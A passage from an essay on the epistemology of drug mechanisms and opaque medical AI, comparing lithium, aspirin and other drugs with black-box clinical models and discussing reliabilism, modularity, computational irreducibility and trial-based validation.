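But the manufacturer also knows how the parts fit together, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. A set of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million parts form about 500 billion pairs, or 25 million for each researcher in a field of 20,000. If each pair took a day to study, the field would need more than 68,000 years.

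But most pairs of molecules do not interact. *Network-driven discovery of repurposable drugs targeting hallmarks of aging* uses a catalogue of 524,156 binding interactions among 18,223 human proteins. These proteins form about 166 million possible pairs, so the catalogue includes roughly 0.3% of them, or about 26 interactions for each of the 20,000 researchers. Biologists have surely missed some interactions, and they can know that two proteins bind without knowing what happens next. Still, a field could study this many interactions, even if one person could not.

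Humphreys accepted that science often divides work so that no one person understands all of it, but said that opacity in computational science has very different sources. If he is right, dividing the work could overcome the opacity of drugs even if it cannot overcome that of simulations.

### Databases and smaller models

The protein catalogue also shows how tools extend memory. Researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might act on ageing, starting with 1,250 genes linked to ageing. A computer could look up the half a million interactions, so the researchers did not have to remember them.

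Philosophers dispute whether someone *knows* what she can look up. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if a man with memory loss constantly relies on a notebook, its contents can count among his beliefs. A protein catalogue is a less convincing case, since nobody has read most of its entries. Durán and Formanek analyse opacity using two conditions, access and surveyability, and a database mainly improves access. A biologist can find any entry in seconds but cannot take in the whole catalogue.

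Ratti and López-Rubio are probably right to be pessimistic about very large diagrams if the diagrams have to stay that large, but researchers can often replace part of a diagram with something simpler.

*Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from frog embryos, whose cells divide in a regular rhythm. The protein complex cyclin B–Cdk1 pushes the cell into division. It also triggers the destruction of cyclin B, which brings the cell back out of division. Three further molecules, GWL, ENSA and PP2A, make the change abrupt, like a switch.

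A detailed model of this circuit has five variables and 13 free parameters, which researchers have to estimate from data. In a reduced model, they replace the three switch molecules with a single S-shaped curve that they measured in experiments. The reduced model has two variables and three free parameters, and produces almost the same rhythm. Researchers can use it to explain why the cells keep dividing, but they still need the detailed model to explain why the switch is abrupt.

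Gelens and colleagues doubt that anyone has yet gained this kind of understanding from whole-cell models. These models have thousands of uncertain parameters, and few researchers have tried to find out why the models behave as they do. But Gelens and colleagues call their claim "contingent, not principled". They think researchers could learn much more from such models by simplifying them one module at a time and testing which parameters matter.

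### Machines as knowers

A computer can hold half a million interactions in memory, so perhaps machines could know a mechanism that humans can't. Humphreys distinguished a *hybrid scenario*, in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from an *automated scenario*, in which machines do all of it. He found the automated scenario more interesting but limited his 2009 article to the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term.

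The difference matters because one can ignore human limits only in the automated scenario. In the hybrid scenario, people still have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their abilities. Humphreys called this the "anthropocentric predicament".

Since opacity is relative to a knower, an AI system that knew every relevant element of lithium's mechanism would refute the claim that no possible knower could know them all. It would refute the claim that humans cannot know them all only if it also passed its knowledge on to people.

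Suppose a psychiatrist could consult such a system. If it only predicted which patients would respond, she could treat them better without understanding why they respond. If it also identified the inositol hypothesis as correct, she would know which explanation is true, much as many people know that E = mc² without being able to derive it.

Or it might give her an account that she could use herself, for example to work out what would happen if a patient took a second drug that affects inositol. She would then understand the mechanism in the sense that Ratti and López-Rubio describe, at least for questions of that kind. But if a person can use the account, then an account simple enough for a person to understand existed all along, and human limits would only have made it hard to find.

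So an AI system can survey a mechanism without people understanding it, and people may find it hard to tell whether they understand it. Gelens and colleagues distinguish understanding from the *sense* of understanding, and warn that a smoothly running simulation can create an illusion of understanding. A fluent explanation from an AI system could have the same effect. One way to check the psychiatrist's understanding would be to ask her to predict what a change would do before she sees the system's answer.

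The claim about human limits is therefore very likely true if it means that no single person could know every element of a typical drug's mechanism, just as no single person could know every element of an airliner. But Ratti and Zuchowski have given no evidence for the stronger reading, that a field of researchers with databases, simplified models and AI systems could never understand how a drug works.

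### Processes without shortcuts

Ratti and Zuchowski do not claim that drug mechanisms are unknowable to every possible knower, but if someone could show that they are, none of the replies above would matter. The most promising argument for this appeals to computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for cases where the only way to find a process's detailed outcome is to run it step by step.

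Wolfram's *Towards a Computational Formalization for Foundations of Medicine* (2025) applies the idea to disease and treatment. The essay describes an imaginary organism made of coloured squares on a grid. The organism grows from one square, and simple rules determine each new row from the row above. If nothing disturbs it, it dies out after 101 steps.

In this model, a disease is a change to the colour of one square, and a treatment is a change to a second square. Wolfram tried all 4,383 possible diseases, and the organism recovered from 380 of them by itself. For one disease he tried 1,554 treatments, and only a few restored the original lifespan exactly. Treatments on neighbouring squares often had very different results.

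Wolfram believes that evolution fills real organisms with irreducible processes, so in general nobody can expect a simple account of what a disturbance will do. He adds that every irreducible process contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features one can predict with a shortcut, and that medicine works when it finds them.

There is little evidence that real bodies behave like this, and Wolfram says he is not modelling any particular part of biology. Even if bodies do behave this way, their mechanisms could still be knowable. Wolfram knows every rule of his organism and can look at every square. Someone who has to run a process to predict it can still know its parts, and a being with enough memory would also know every step after running it.

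Irreducible processes can also have predictable features. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 simplest cellular automaton rules, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the blocks.

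Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and counted a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A row of nine groups at 1, with zeros on either side, therefore loses one group at each end per step, going from 9 to 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each step of rule 128 corresponds to three steps of rule 146. So if a row contains 27 cells at 1, lined up with the groups, and zeros everywhere else, anybody can work out that no group will be all 1 after 15 steps, without following the individual cells.

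Israeli and Goldenfeld found rules for the blocks in 240 of the 256 cases. They do not know whether the other 16 have no such rules or whether finding them would take more computing power. Not all of the rules they found are simplifications, because the new rule is sometimes as complicated as the old one. For rule 110, the only one of the 256 that they describe as proven irreducible, the predictable version they found was trivial, because it tracks a pattern that can occur only at the start.

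*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and says that irreducibility "is not absolute" but reflects our failure to find the right variables. This is too strong, because we cannot use the groups of three to predict what each cell will do. They are useful for a different kind of question, which is often the kind a doctor has. She doesn't need to know where each molecule of spironolactone will go to ask whether the drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

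### What nobody can measure in a living body

Doctors have nothing close to what Wolfram calls "cell-by-cell" information about a patient. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the strongest version of this point in a 1932 lecture, where he argued that trying to find out what every atom in an animal was doing would kill the animal.

If Bohr was right, nobody could ever know everything about one animal at one time. But a drug's mechanism of action recurs across cells, so biologists can destroy one cell a minute after giving the drug and another after two minutes, then piece together the sequence. For example, researchers identified the enzyme that aspirin blocks in platelets without keeping the platelets intact. The complete history of one patient's response remains out of reach.

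Indirect measurements have a different weakness, which is that more than one explanation may fit them. Suppose someone swallows a 100-milligram tablet and the drug's concentration in the blood reaches 1 milligram per litre. Half the drug may have entered the blood and spread through the equivalent of 50 litres of fluid, or all of it may have entered and spread through the equivalent of 100 litres. Ignoring any drug the body has already removed, both explanations give 1 milligram per litre, and no number of blood samples taken after a tablet can show which is correct.

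Gelens and colleagues call this problem parameter non-identifiability, and it affects many large models in biology. But whether it arises depends on which measurements have been made. In this example, pharmacologists can inject the drug into a vein, so that all of it reaches the blood, and then compare the results.

Even with perfect measurements, pharmacologists would be in roughly the same position as AI researchers, who have full access to a process they cannot fully explain. Stein and Raidl suggest that some sources of opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, because removing sensitivity or feedback from training would fundamentally change how networks learn.

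That claim concerns what engineers can remove, which differs from what researchers can understand. Removing the feedback from *E. coli*'s search for food would change how the bacterium searches, but biologists have explained how that feedback works.

### Differences between patients

Patients also differ from one another, so there may be no single mechanism to know. Wolfram gave the same disease and treatment to 64 genetic variants of the imaginary organism, all of which looked identical when healthy. The treatment still worked for some, but many had side effects, often dramatic ones.

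However, variation can be simple to describe. The painkiller codeine works mostly because a liver enzyme, CYP2D6, converts some of it to morphine. People who inherit no working copy of the enzyme's gene get little relief, while people with extra copies can make dangerous amounts of morphine from an ordinary dose. One schema with a blank for the enzyme's activity covers all of them.

A drug's effect is harder to work out when many genes influence it. If 20 genes each come in two forms, there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. A pharmacologist needs only 20 facts if each gene adds its own effect regardless of the others, but she may need a million if each gene's effect depends on all the rest. With 33 genes there are about 8.6 billion combinations, more than there are people, so most could never appear in a clinical trial.

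This is a good argument that observing patients might never be enough, but it does not show that nobody could know the mechanism. Someone who knew how the products of the 33 genes affect one another might be able to work out what a new combination would do. How feasible that is depends on how far one can study the parts separately.

### Understanding a system in pieces

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic reason for optimism in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He described complex systems as having many parts that interact in nonsimple ways, so even someone who knows the parts and their laws cannot easily infer what the whole will do. He concluded that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

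But he thought that most complex systems in nature have a structure that makes the task easier. His example is a building with perfect outside insulation, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle at first, but it becomes nearly even within each room after a few hours and throughout the building after a few days. With ten rooms of ten cubicles each, an observer needs 100 thermometers at the start but only ten after the first few hours.

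Simon called such systems *nearly decomposable*. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods depends only on their aggregate behaviour, as a room depends on the average temperature next door. Simon used this idea to answer the physicist Walter Elsasser, who had argued in 1958 that the structural details of a cell's protein molecules would in time affect higher levels of its organisation. He said Elsasser had ignored how much a hierarchy of subsystems simplifies the description.

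To explain why nature would contain such systems, Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which takes 111 small assemblies in all.

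If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus finishes a watch without interruption only about 43 times in a million attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. With either ratio, evolution should produce complex things much faster if it can build them from stable parts.

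Povich and Craver consider the objection that watches don't reproduce and that evolution does not put organisms together one component at a time. They answer that the main point is stability, since an organism can repair or regulate one module without disturbing the rest. They also accept that some mechanisms have no modules between the whole and its smallest parts.

Experiments on human cells give Simon some support. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* reports on pairs of genes that affect each other, such as MAPK1 and MAPK3. Many cells can survive the loss of either gene but not of both. Interacting pairs were 5 to 16 times as common within groups of genes that work together as among genes chosen at random. The researchers had picked groups whose genes were closely related in function, so the figure may be lower for the genome as a whole.

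Other evidence suggests that the modules are not fully separate. *Computational Mapping of Hedgehog Pathway Kinase Module Predicts Node-Specific Craniofacial Phenotypes* sorts 186 genes into six modules but also finds links between growth signals, the body clock and the response to low oxygen, with one enzyme, CK1δ, connecting several modules. Some of these links rest only on genes being active together, which is weak evidence that they affect each other.

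Biological parts can also change their behaviour when they are connected. According to *Modular decomposition and analysis of biological networks* (2014), some synthetic biologists conclude from this that modularity is not a built-in property of the parts. Mathematical biologists reply that it may still be possible in theory to divide a network into modules, though the boundaries may not be where one expects.

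Researchers also disagree about whether any system resists such division in principle. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes systems with strong, nonlinear interactions as basically not decomposable. It also reports the opposing view that the difficulty comes only from the limits of our understanding and that new mathematics will overcome it. Mathematics has already done so for small systems, such as the switch that commits a cell to destroying itself, but that is weak evidence that it can do so for a whole brain.

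In economics, most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but Simon had to make an exception for consumers, who buy from nearly all of them. The bloodstream plays a similar role in the body. Spironolactone acts mainly in the kidney, but the potassium it causes the kidney to retain can disturb heart rhythm. A pharmacologist can handle this by tracking blood potassium, an aggregate of the kind Simon described.

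He also warned that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchical, people may be largely unable to observe or understand them. This could bias the evidence from drugs. Pharmacologists may understand how aspirin affects clotting partly because platelets are so easy to study apart from the rest of the body, in which case their success is little evidence that they can understand lithium too. If lithium steadies mood only through many systems that nobody can study separately, its mechanism may be impossible for people to understand, but nobody has shown that it works this way.

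## Relying on drugs and models that are not understood

Doctors prescribe lithium although how it works is not settled, because clinical trials have shown that it helps many patients. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors could also rely on opaque AI if it passed similar tests. His comparison of drugs with such AI prompted Ratti and Zuchowski's footnote.

### Trials in place of explanations

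London argued that medicine is seldom like structural engineering, where an expert can explain why a bridge will carry its load. Doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works, and plausible theories about treatments have often turned out to be false. London was answering critics who expect medical experts to explain their advice as an engineer can, and who say that doctors should not follow a system that cannot justify its advice.

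Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, discuss drugs that suppress the extra heartbeats some patients have after a heart attack. Doctors believed that these beats raised the risk of sudden death, so they expected the drugs to save lives. Researchers then ran a trial that randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. After ten months, 4.5% of the patients on two of the drugs had died of cardiac arrest or a disturbed heart rhythm, against 1.2% of those on placebo, a difference of 33 deaths per 1,000 patients.

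The trial could show this without any theory of how the drugs worked, because random assignment tends to spread the patients' other differences evenly between the groups. London wants developers to test medical AI in the same way. They would first try a system on cases that were not in its training data, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure what happens to patients. Hospitals would use it only for the tasks on which it had succeeded, much as regulators license a drug for particular conditions. London adds that a preference for simpler, more transparent systems harms patients if those systems miss more disease.

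Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a well-known case in which a system rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The patients with asthma were less likely to die, but only because hospitals gave them intensive care. Critics conclude that people must be able to read a model to catch such problems. London replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care.

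London is right about the prediction, but a hospital still has to notice the misuse. A trial might reveal it only after doctors had given some asthmatic patients too little care. Someone who could see that the model counted asthma as protective could object beforehand. As a third option, Ratti and Zuchowski suggest documenting that the data came from patients who had received aggressive treatment. That would work if somebody thought to ask how treatment affected the data.

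Like Ratti and Zuchowski's comparison, London's argument depends only on our present ignorance of how drugs work, not on drugs being essentially opaque. A good trial of aspirin for pain in 1960 would have provided equally strong evidence whether or not Vane later explained how the drug works.

### An analogy that suggests a method

Ratti and Zuchowski list three features that London finds in both medicine and machine learning. Researchers in both fields rely on associations, have little theory to support them, and often cannot explain how their products work. These similarities could tempt someone to infer that trials will work for AI because they work for drugs. The philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned in the same way in 1785, when he suggested that other planets might have life because they resemble the earth.

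Ratti and Zuchowski reject this reading. Even for drugs, the three features do not imply that trials work; medical researchers learned from experience that they do. Ratti and Zuchowski instead call the analogy *generative*, meaning that it suggests a research strategy without predicting anything about AI.

They illustrate this with Gamow, who treated the link between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating a four-letter code into a twenty-letter one. Researchers began testing possible codes, which proved fruitful. The example is even better than they make it, because Gamow was wrong about the holes in DNA and still posed a useful question. Other such analogies fail, such as Lord Kelvin's treatment of atoms as vortices in the 1860s, which physicists eventually abandoned.

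A generative analogy is harder to attack than a predictive one, because AI can differ from drugs in many ways without making the strategy useless. It also proves less, since nobody can know from the analogy alone that the strategy will succeed.

The strategy comes from work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman on how a molecule becomes a treatment. They argue that a drug is therapeutic only under certain conditions, which they call an *intervention ensemble*. Trials gradually establish these conditions: how to give the drug, to whom, and with what expected outcome. For spironolactone, the ensemble would include the dose, the kinds of heart failure it helps, and the potassium level above which doctors should not prescribe it. Ratti and Zuchowski consider the testing process reliable if it mostly promotes treatments that work and stops those that don't.

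They propose a *learning ensemble* for AI, which would record the data, equipment and users that developers built a system for, how well it performs, and its purpose. The record should give people reason to trust the system where its developers tested it (*ensemble-reliability*) and help them judge whether it will work elsewhere (*use-reliability*).

One of their examples shows why a performance score is not enough. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported that a model could detect cancer from traces of microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy. But databases of microbial DNA contain many mislabelled human sequences, and in 2023 Gihawi and colleagues showed that the supposed microbial signatures were not real. Some of the microbes were species known only from extreme environments. Biologists could see that something was wrong without examining the model's weights, but they needed to know a good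 deal about genomes and microbes.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek had already defended a similar position about simulations. They begin with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone understands the process. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but we can't expect the same of a bad machine that made a good cup by luck.

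Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, says that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. The simulation stays as opaque as before, but nobody has to check 10^15 steps in order to trust it. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Programmers verify the program, and scientists validate it by comparing its results with measurements.
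- *Robustness.* Models built in different ways give the same result.
- *Track record.* The techniques have succeeded or failed in earlier work.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge the assumptions and the range of believable results.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other divided the population into groups and treated the people in each as much more alike. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. In the group simulation, 5% to 10% more of the population fell ill, which the researchers traced to its simpler picture of who meets whom. The comparison therefore gives more reason to trust the predicted timing of the peak than the predicted size of the epidemic.

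Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman. On the simplest form of reliabilism, a belief can be justified even if nobody has any reason to think the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek require scientists to give reasons for trusting their methods of testing, and those reasons may rest on further methods. They admit they cannot say where this chain ends. Drug trials have an advantage over many simulations because the chain can end with something as simple as counting deaths.

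The strength of a track record also depends on the number and variety of cases in it. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases, the chance that it makes none in 300 independent tests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 tests without a dangerous mistake are good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only for cases like those in the tests.

Ratti and Zuchowski agree with Durán and Formanek that people can manage the risks of opacity without removing it. They say their account differs in three ways: it covers only machine learning, it explains in more detail how each piece of information supports reliability, and it separates reliability in the original setting from reliability in a new one. The third difference is the most valuable, because several objections to the drug comparison concern systems used outside the setting where their developers tested them.

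### Whether a model is enough like a drug

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) wrote *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* in reply to a paper in which Durán and Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medical AI. They end by noting two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a natural fact, whereas how algorithms work depends on us. They offer these remarks as a starting point for further work and do not develop them.

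In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) uses the first difference to answer what he calls the "proof is in the pudding" argument, that if we use reliable drugs without understanding them, we should do the same with reliable AI. He distinguishes *locked* systems, which stop changing once training ends, from *adaptive* ones, which keep learning in use. Doctors may therefore be using an adaptive system that has changed since it passed a trial.

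Regulators could require developers to lock and retest each version, but trials are slow. If a developer updates a system every month and a trial takes a year, the results apply to a version twelve updates old. Knowledge of mechanisms helps with this problem in drugs. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, explain that regulators ask for less trial evidence for a near-copy of a biological medicine if its structure and function are similar enough to the original's. It is much harder to tell whether a retrained network is a near-copy of the old one in the ways that matter.

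Stier's objection is strong against adaptive systems. He extends it to locked systems because they may draw on new databases, but he admits that a hospital can keep both the sources and the weights fixed.

His other objection is less convincing. Stier says that a system's success in a population does not establish that it will succeed for a particular patient, and that this problem becomes serious when nobody understands the algorithm. But lithium has the same problem, since no laboratory test shows in advance who will respond, so if the objection rules out opaque AI, it also rules out lithium.

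Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that stays the same when the world changes. The system learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. After the factory closes, it still overestimates the danger to people with that postcode for years. This problem is not unique to AI, since drugs can also become less effective when the world changes, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant.

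The example is a bigger problem for computational reliabilism than for London's view. When a surgeon removes a harmless tumour, the patient survives and the operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment, and London already asks for trials that measure patients' outcomes.

As for the second difference, nobody chooses the individual weights of a network, and how they work once training ends is as much a matter of fact as how aspirin works. But developers do choose what kind of system to build, and they can sometimes use a model that people can read, whereas pharmacologists cannot exchange the human body for a more transparent one.

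Whether that choice reduces accuracy is disputed. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, argue that the best explainable algorithm can at most equal the accuracy of the best algorithm overall, since explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms. This is true, but the two could be equally accurate. The argument also concerns the best *possible* algorithms, while a hospital has to choose among the ones that exist.

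### How well results carry over

Blackman and Veerapen also quote an objection from the philosopher Thomas Grote, who says that the results of drug trials often transfer to ordinary practice, while those of AI trials may not transfer even to another hospital in the same city. His example is a model that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. It did better than specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

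An AI system can also become less useful when the mix of patients changes, even if the model and its error rates stay the same. Suppose a model detects 90% of the people who have a disease and clears 90% of those who do not. If half of the people tested have the disease, 90% of the model's positive results are correct. If a hospital then uses the model to screen 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease, it correctly flags 90 people and wrongly flags 990, so only about 8% of its positive results are correct.

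Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor transfer comes from the quality of the algorithm and its training data. Developers can disclose what data they used, and doctors can check whether their own patients resemble the people in it. Explaining each output would not guarantee that the system works elsewhere. This is a fair reply, but doctors have to know which similarities matter, and few would have thought to compare the lighting.

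Grote's contrast is also too favourable to drugs. Howick and colleagues report that trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of the patients who might have taken part. The anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but killed some elderly patients once doctors prescribed it widely. The liver breaks the drug down, and does so less well in frail old people.

Drugs and models therefore differ in the degree to which their results depend on where they are used. Aspirin acts on nearly the same enzyme in Bangkok as in Boston, but the results of a model that reads images also depend on the camera, the lighting and the habits of the staff.

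### What doctors owe their patients

Some critics of opaque AI argue that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis to the patient, both out of respect and so that the patient can consent to treatment. Defenders of opaque systems reply that consent has never required explaining how a treatment works. Patients who take lithium, for example, need to know its benefits and risks, but not how it affects inositol. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found no agreement and no trend towards it.

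Blackman and Veerapen agree with the defenders, as long as a doctor makes the final decision. They argue that a doctor who uses AI alongside other evidence can explain her own reasoning to the patient. They add that an explanation from the AI would not help a doctor who has no other evidence, because she could not judge it.

This second point overlooks that a doctor with no opinion about a scan could still distrust a model if she learned that its answer depended on a label in the corner of the image. Ratti and Zuchowski accept that explanation tools can expose such *shortcuts*, and they cite models that were supposed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied partly on how hospitals had positioned the patients.

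The lithium comparison also leaves out a difference in what the doctor does not know. Blackman and Veerapen quote Berman Chan, who points out that doctors do not know how lithium works but do know which factors led them to prescribe it. They can say that the patient has bipolar disorder and resembles the people whom lithium helped in trials. When a diagnosis is opaque, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient led to it.

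Blackman and Veerapen compare an opaque diagnosis to one that doctors reach by excluding the alternatives. But a doctor who does that can list the alternatives and say why she rejected each. The comparison therefore doesn't answer Chan's objection, though the objection applies only to relying on an opaque diagnosis by itself, not to using one as a reason for further tests.

Véliz and colleagues add that an opaque system can hide value judgements. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to tell whether the recommendation favours a longer life over less pain. Developers could partly solve this by publishing the system's training goal, which does not require explaining its weights.

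### What partial knowledge of a mechanism adds

London warns against putting explanations ahead of trials, but partial explanations can support conclusions that trials alone cannot. Aronson and colleagues argue that regulators should review evidence about mechanisms as systematically as they review trials. Their most striking example is ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis.

People with cystic fibrosis have a faulty version of a gene called CFTR, whose protein helps salt and water pass in and out of cells. Many different mutations cause the disease, and ivacaftor works against only some of them. Several are so rare that researchers could never find enough patients for a trial. In May 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless extended the drug's licence to several untested mutations. The reasoning ran roughly as follows:

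1. Trials had shown that ivacaftor helps patients with certain mutations.
2. The disease arises because cells fail to control the movement of salt and water, so restoring this function should help patients.
3. In the laboratory, ivacaftor restored the function in cells with other mutations.
4. So it should help patients with those mutations too.

The earlier trials had shown that the drug's effect on cells could benefit patients, so nobody needed to know every step between its effect on cells and its effect on the lungs. The inference from cells to patients could still fail for a mutation that causes another defect that the laboratory test does not detect.

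Howick and colleagues are much more doubtful about using mechanisms to apply results from one population to another. Researchers may have missed part of the mechanism, as they did with the heart drugs, and laboratory findings may not hold in patients. Some drugs also have paradoxical effects. For example, some epilepsy drugs occasionally cause seizures.

They also raise a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the *extrapolator's circle*. Researchers have to study a mechanism in humans to know that it works the same way in rats and humans. But once they know how it works in humans, the rat study seems redundant.

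Steel's own example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that causes liver cancer. Rats, mice and humans all convert it into the same compound. Mice are then very good at making that compound harmless, while rats and humans are not. Steel concluded that rats are a better guide than mice to the danger for humans. Howick and colleagues object that this comparison relied on studies of human metabolism and human blood samples, so Steel has not escaped the circle of having to study humans to find out which animals can stand in for them.

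The objection goes too far. The human studies showed how people process aflatoxin, but not how many of them would develop cancer, and nobody could ethically feed it to them to find out. The evidence about cancer came from rats. Similarly, laboratory tests of ivacaftor covered the new mutations, while trials covered the benefit to patients. In both cases, researchers combined incomplete evidence about the group they cared about with fuller evidence about another group.

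Howick and colleagues accept that knowing a drug's mechanism sometimes helps, often by giving doctors a reason for caution. For example, anyone who knew that the liver breaks down benoxaprofen had reason to worry about giving it to frail old people before some of them died.

Partial knowledge of an AI model can provide the same kind of warning. An example from Ratti and Zuchowski suggests this, although they call transparency "redundant" on their account. They imagine a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, and after a few years those symptoms become less common. A hospital that knew the model relied on loss of smell could retest it as soon as doctors noticed the change, without knowing anything else about how the model worked.
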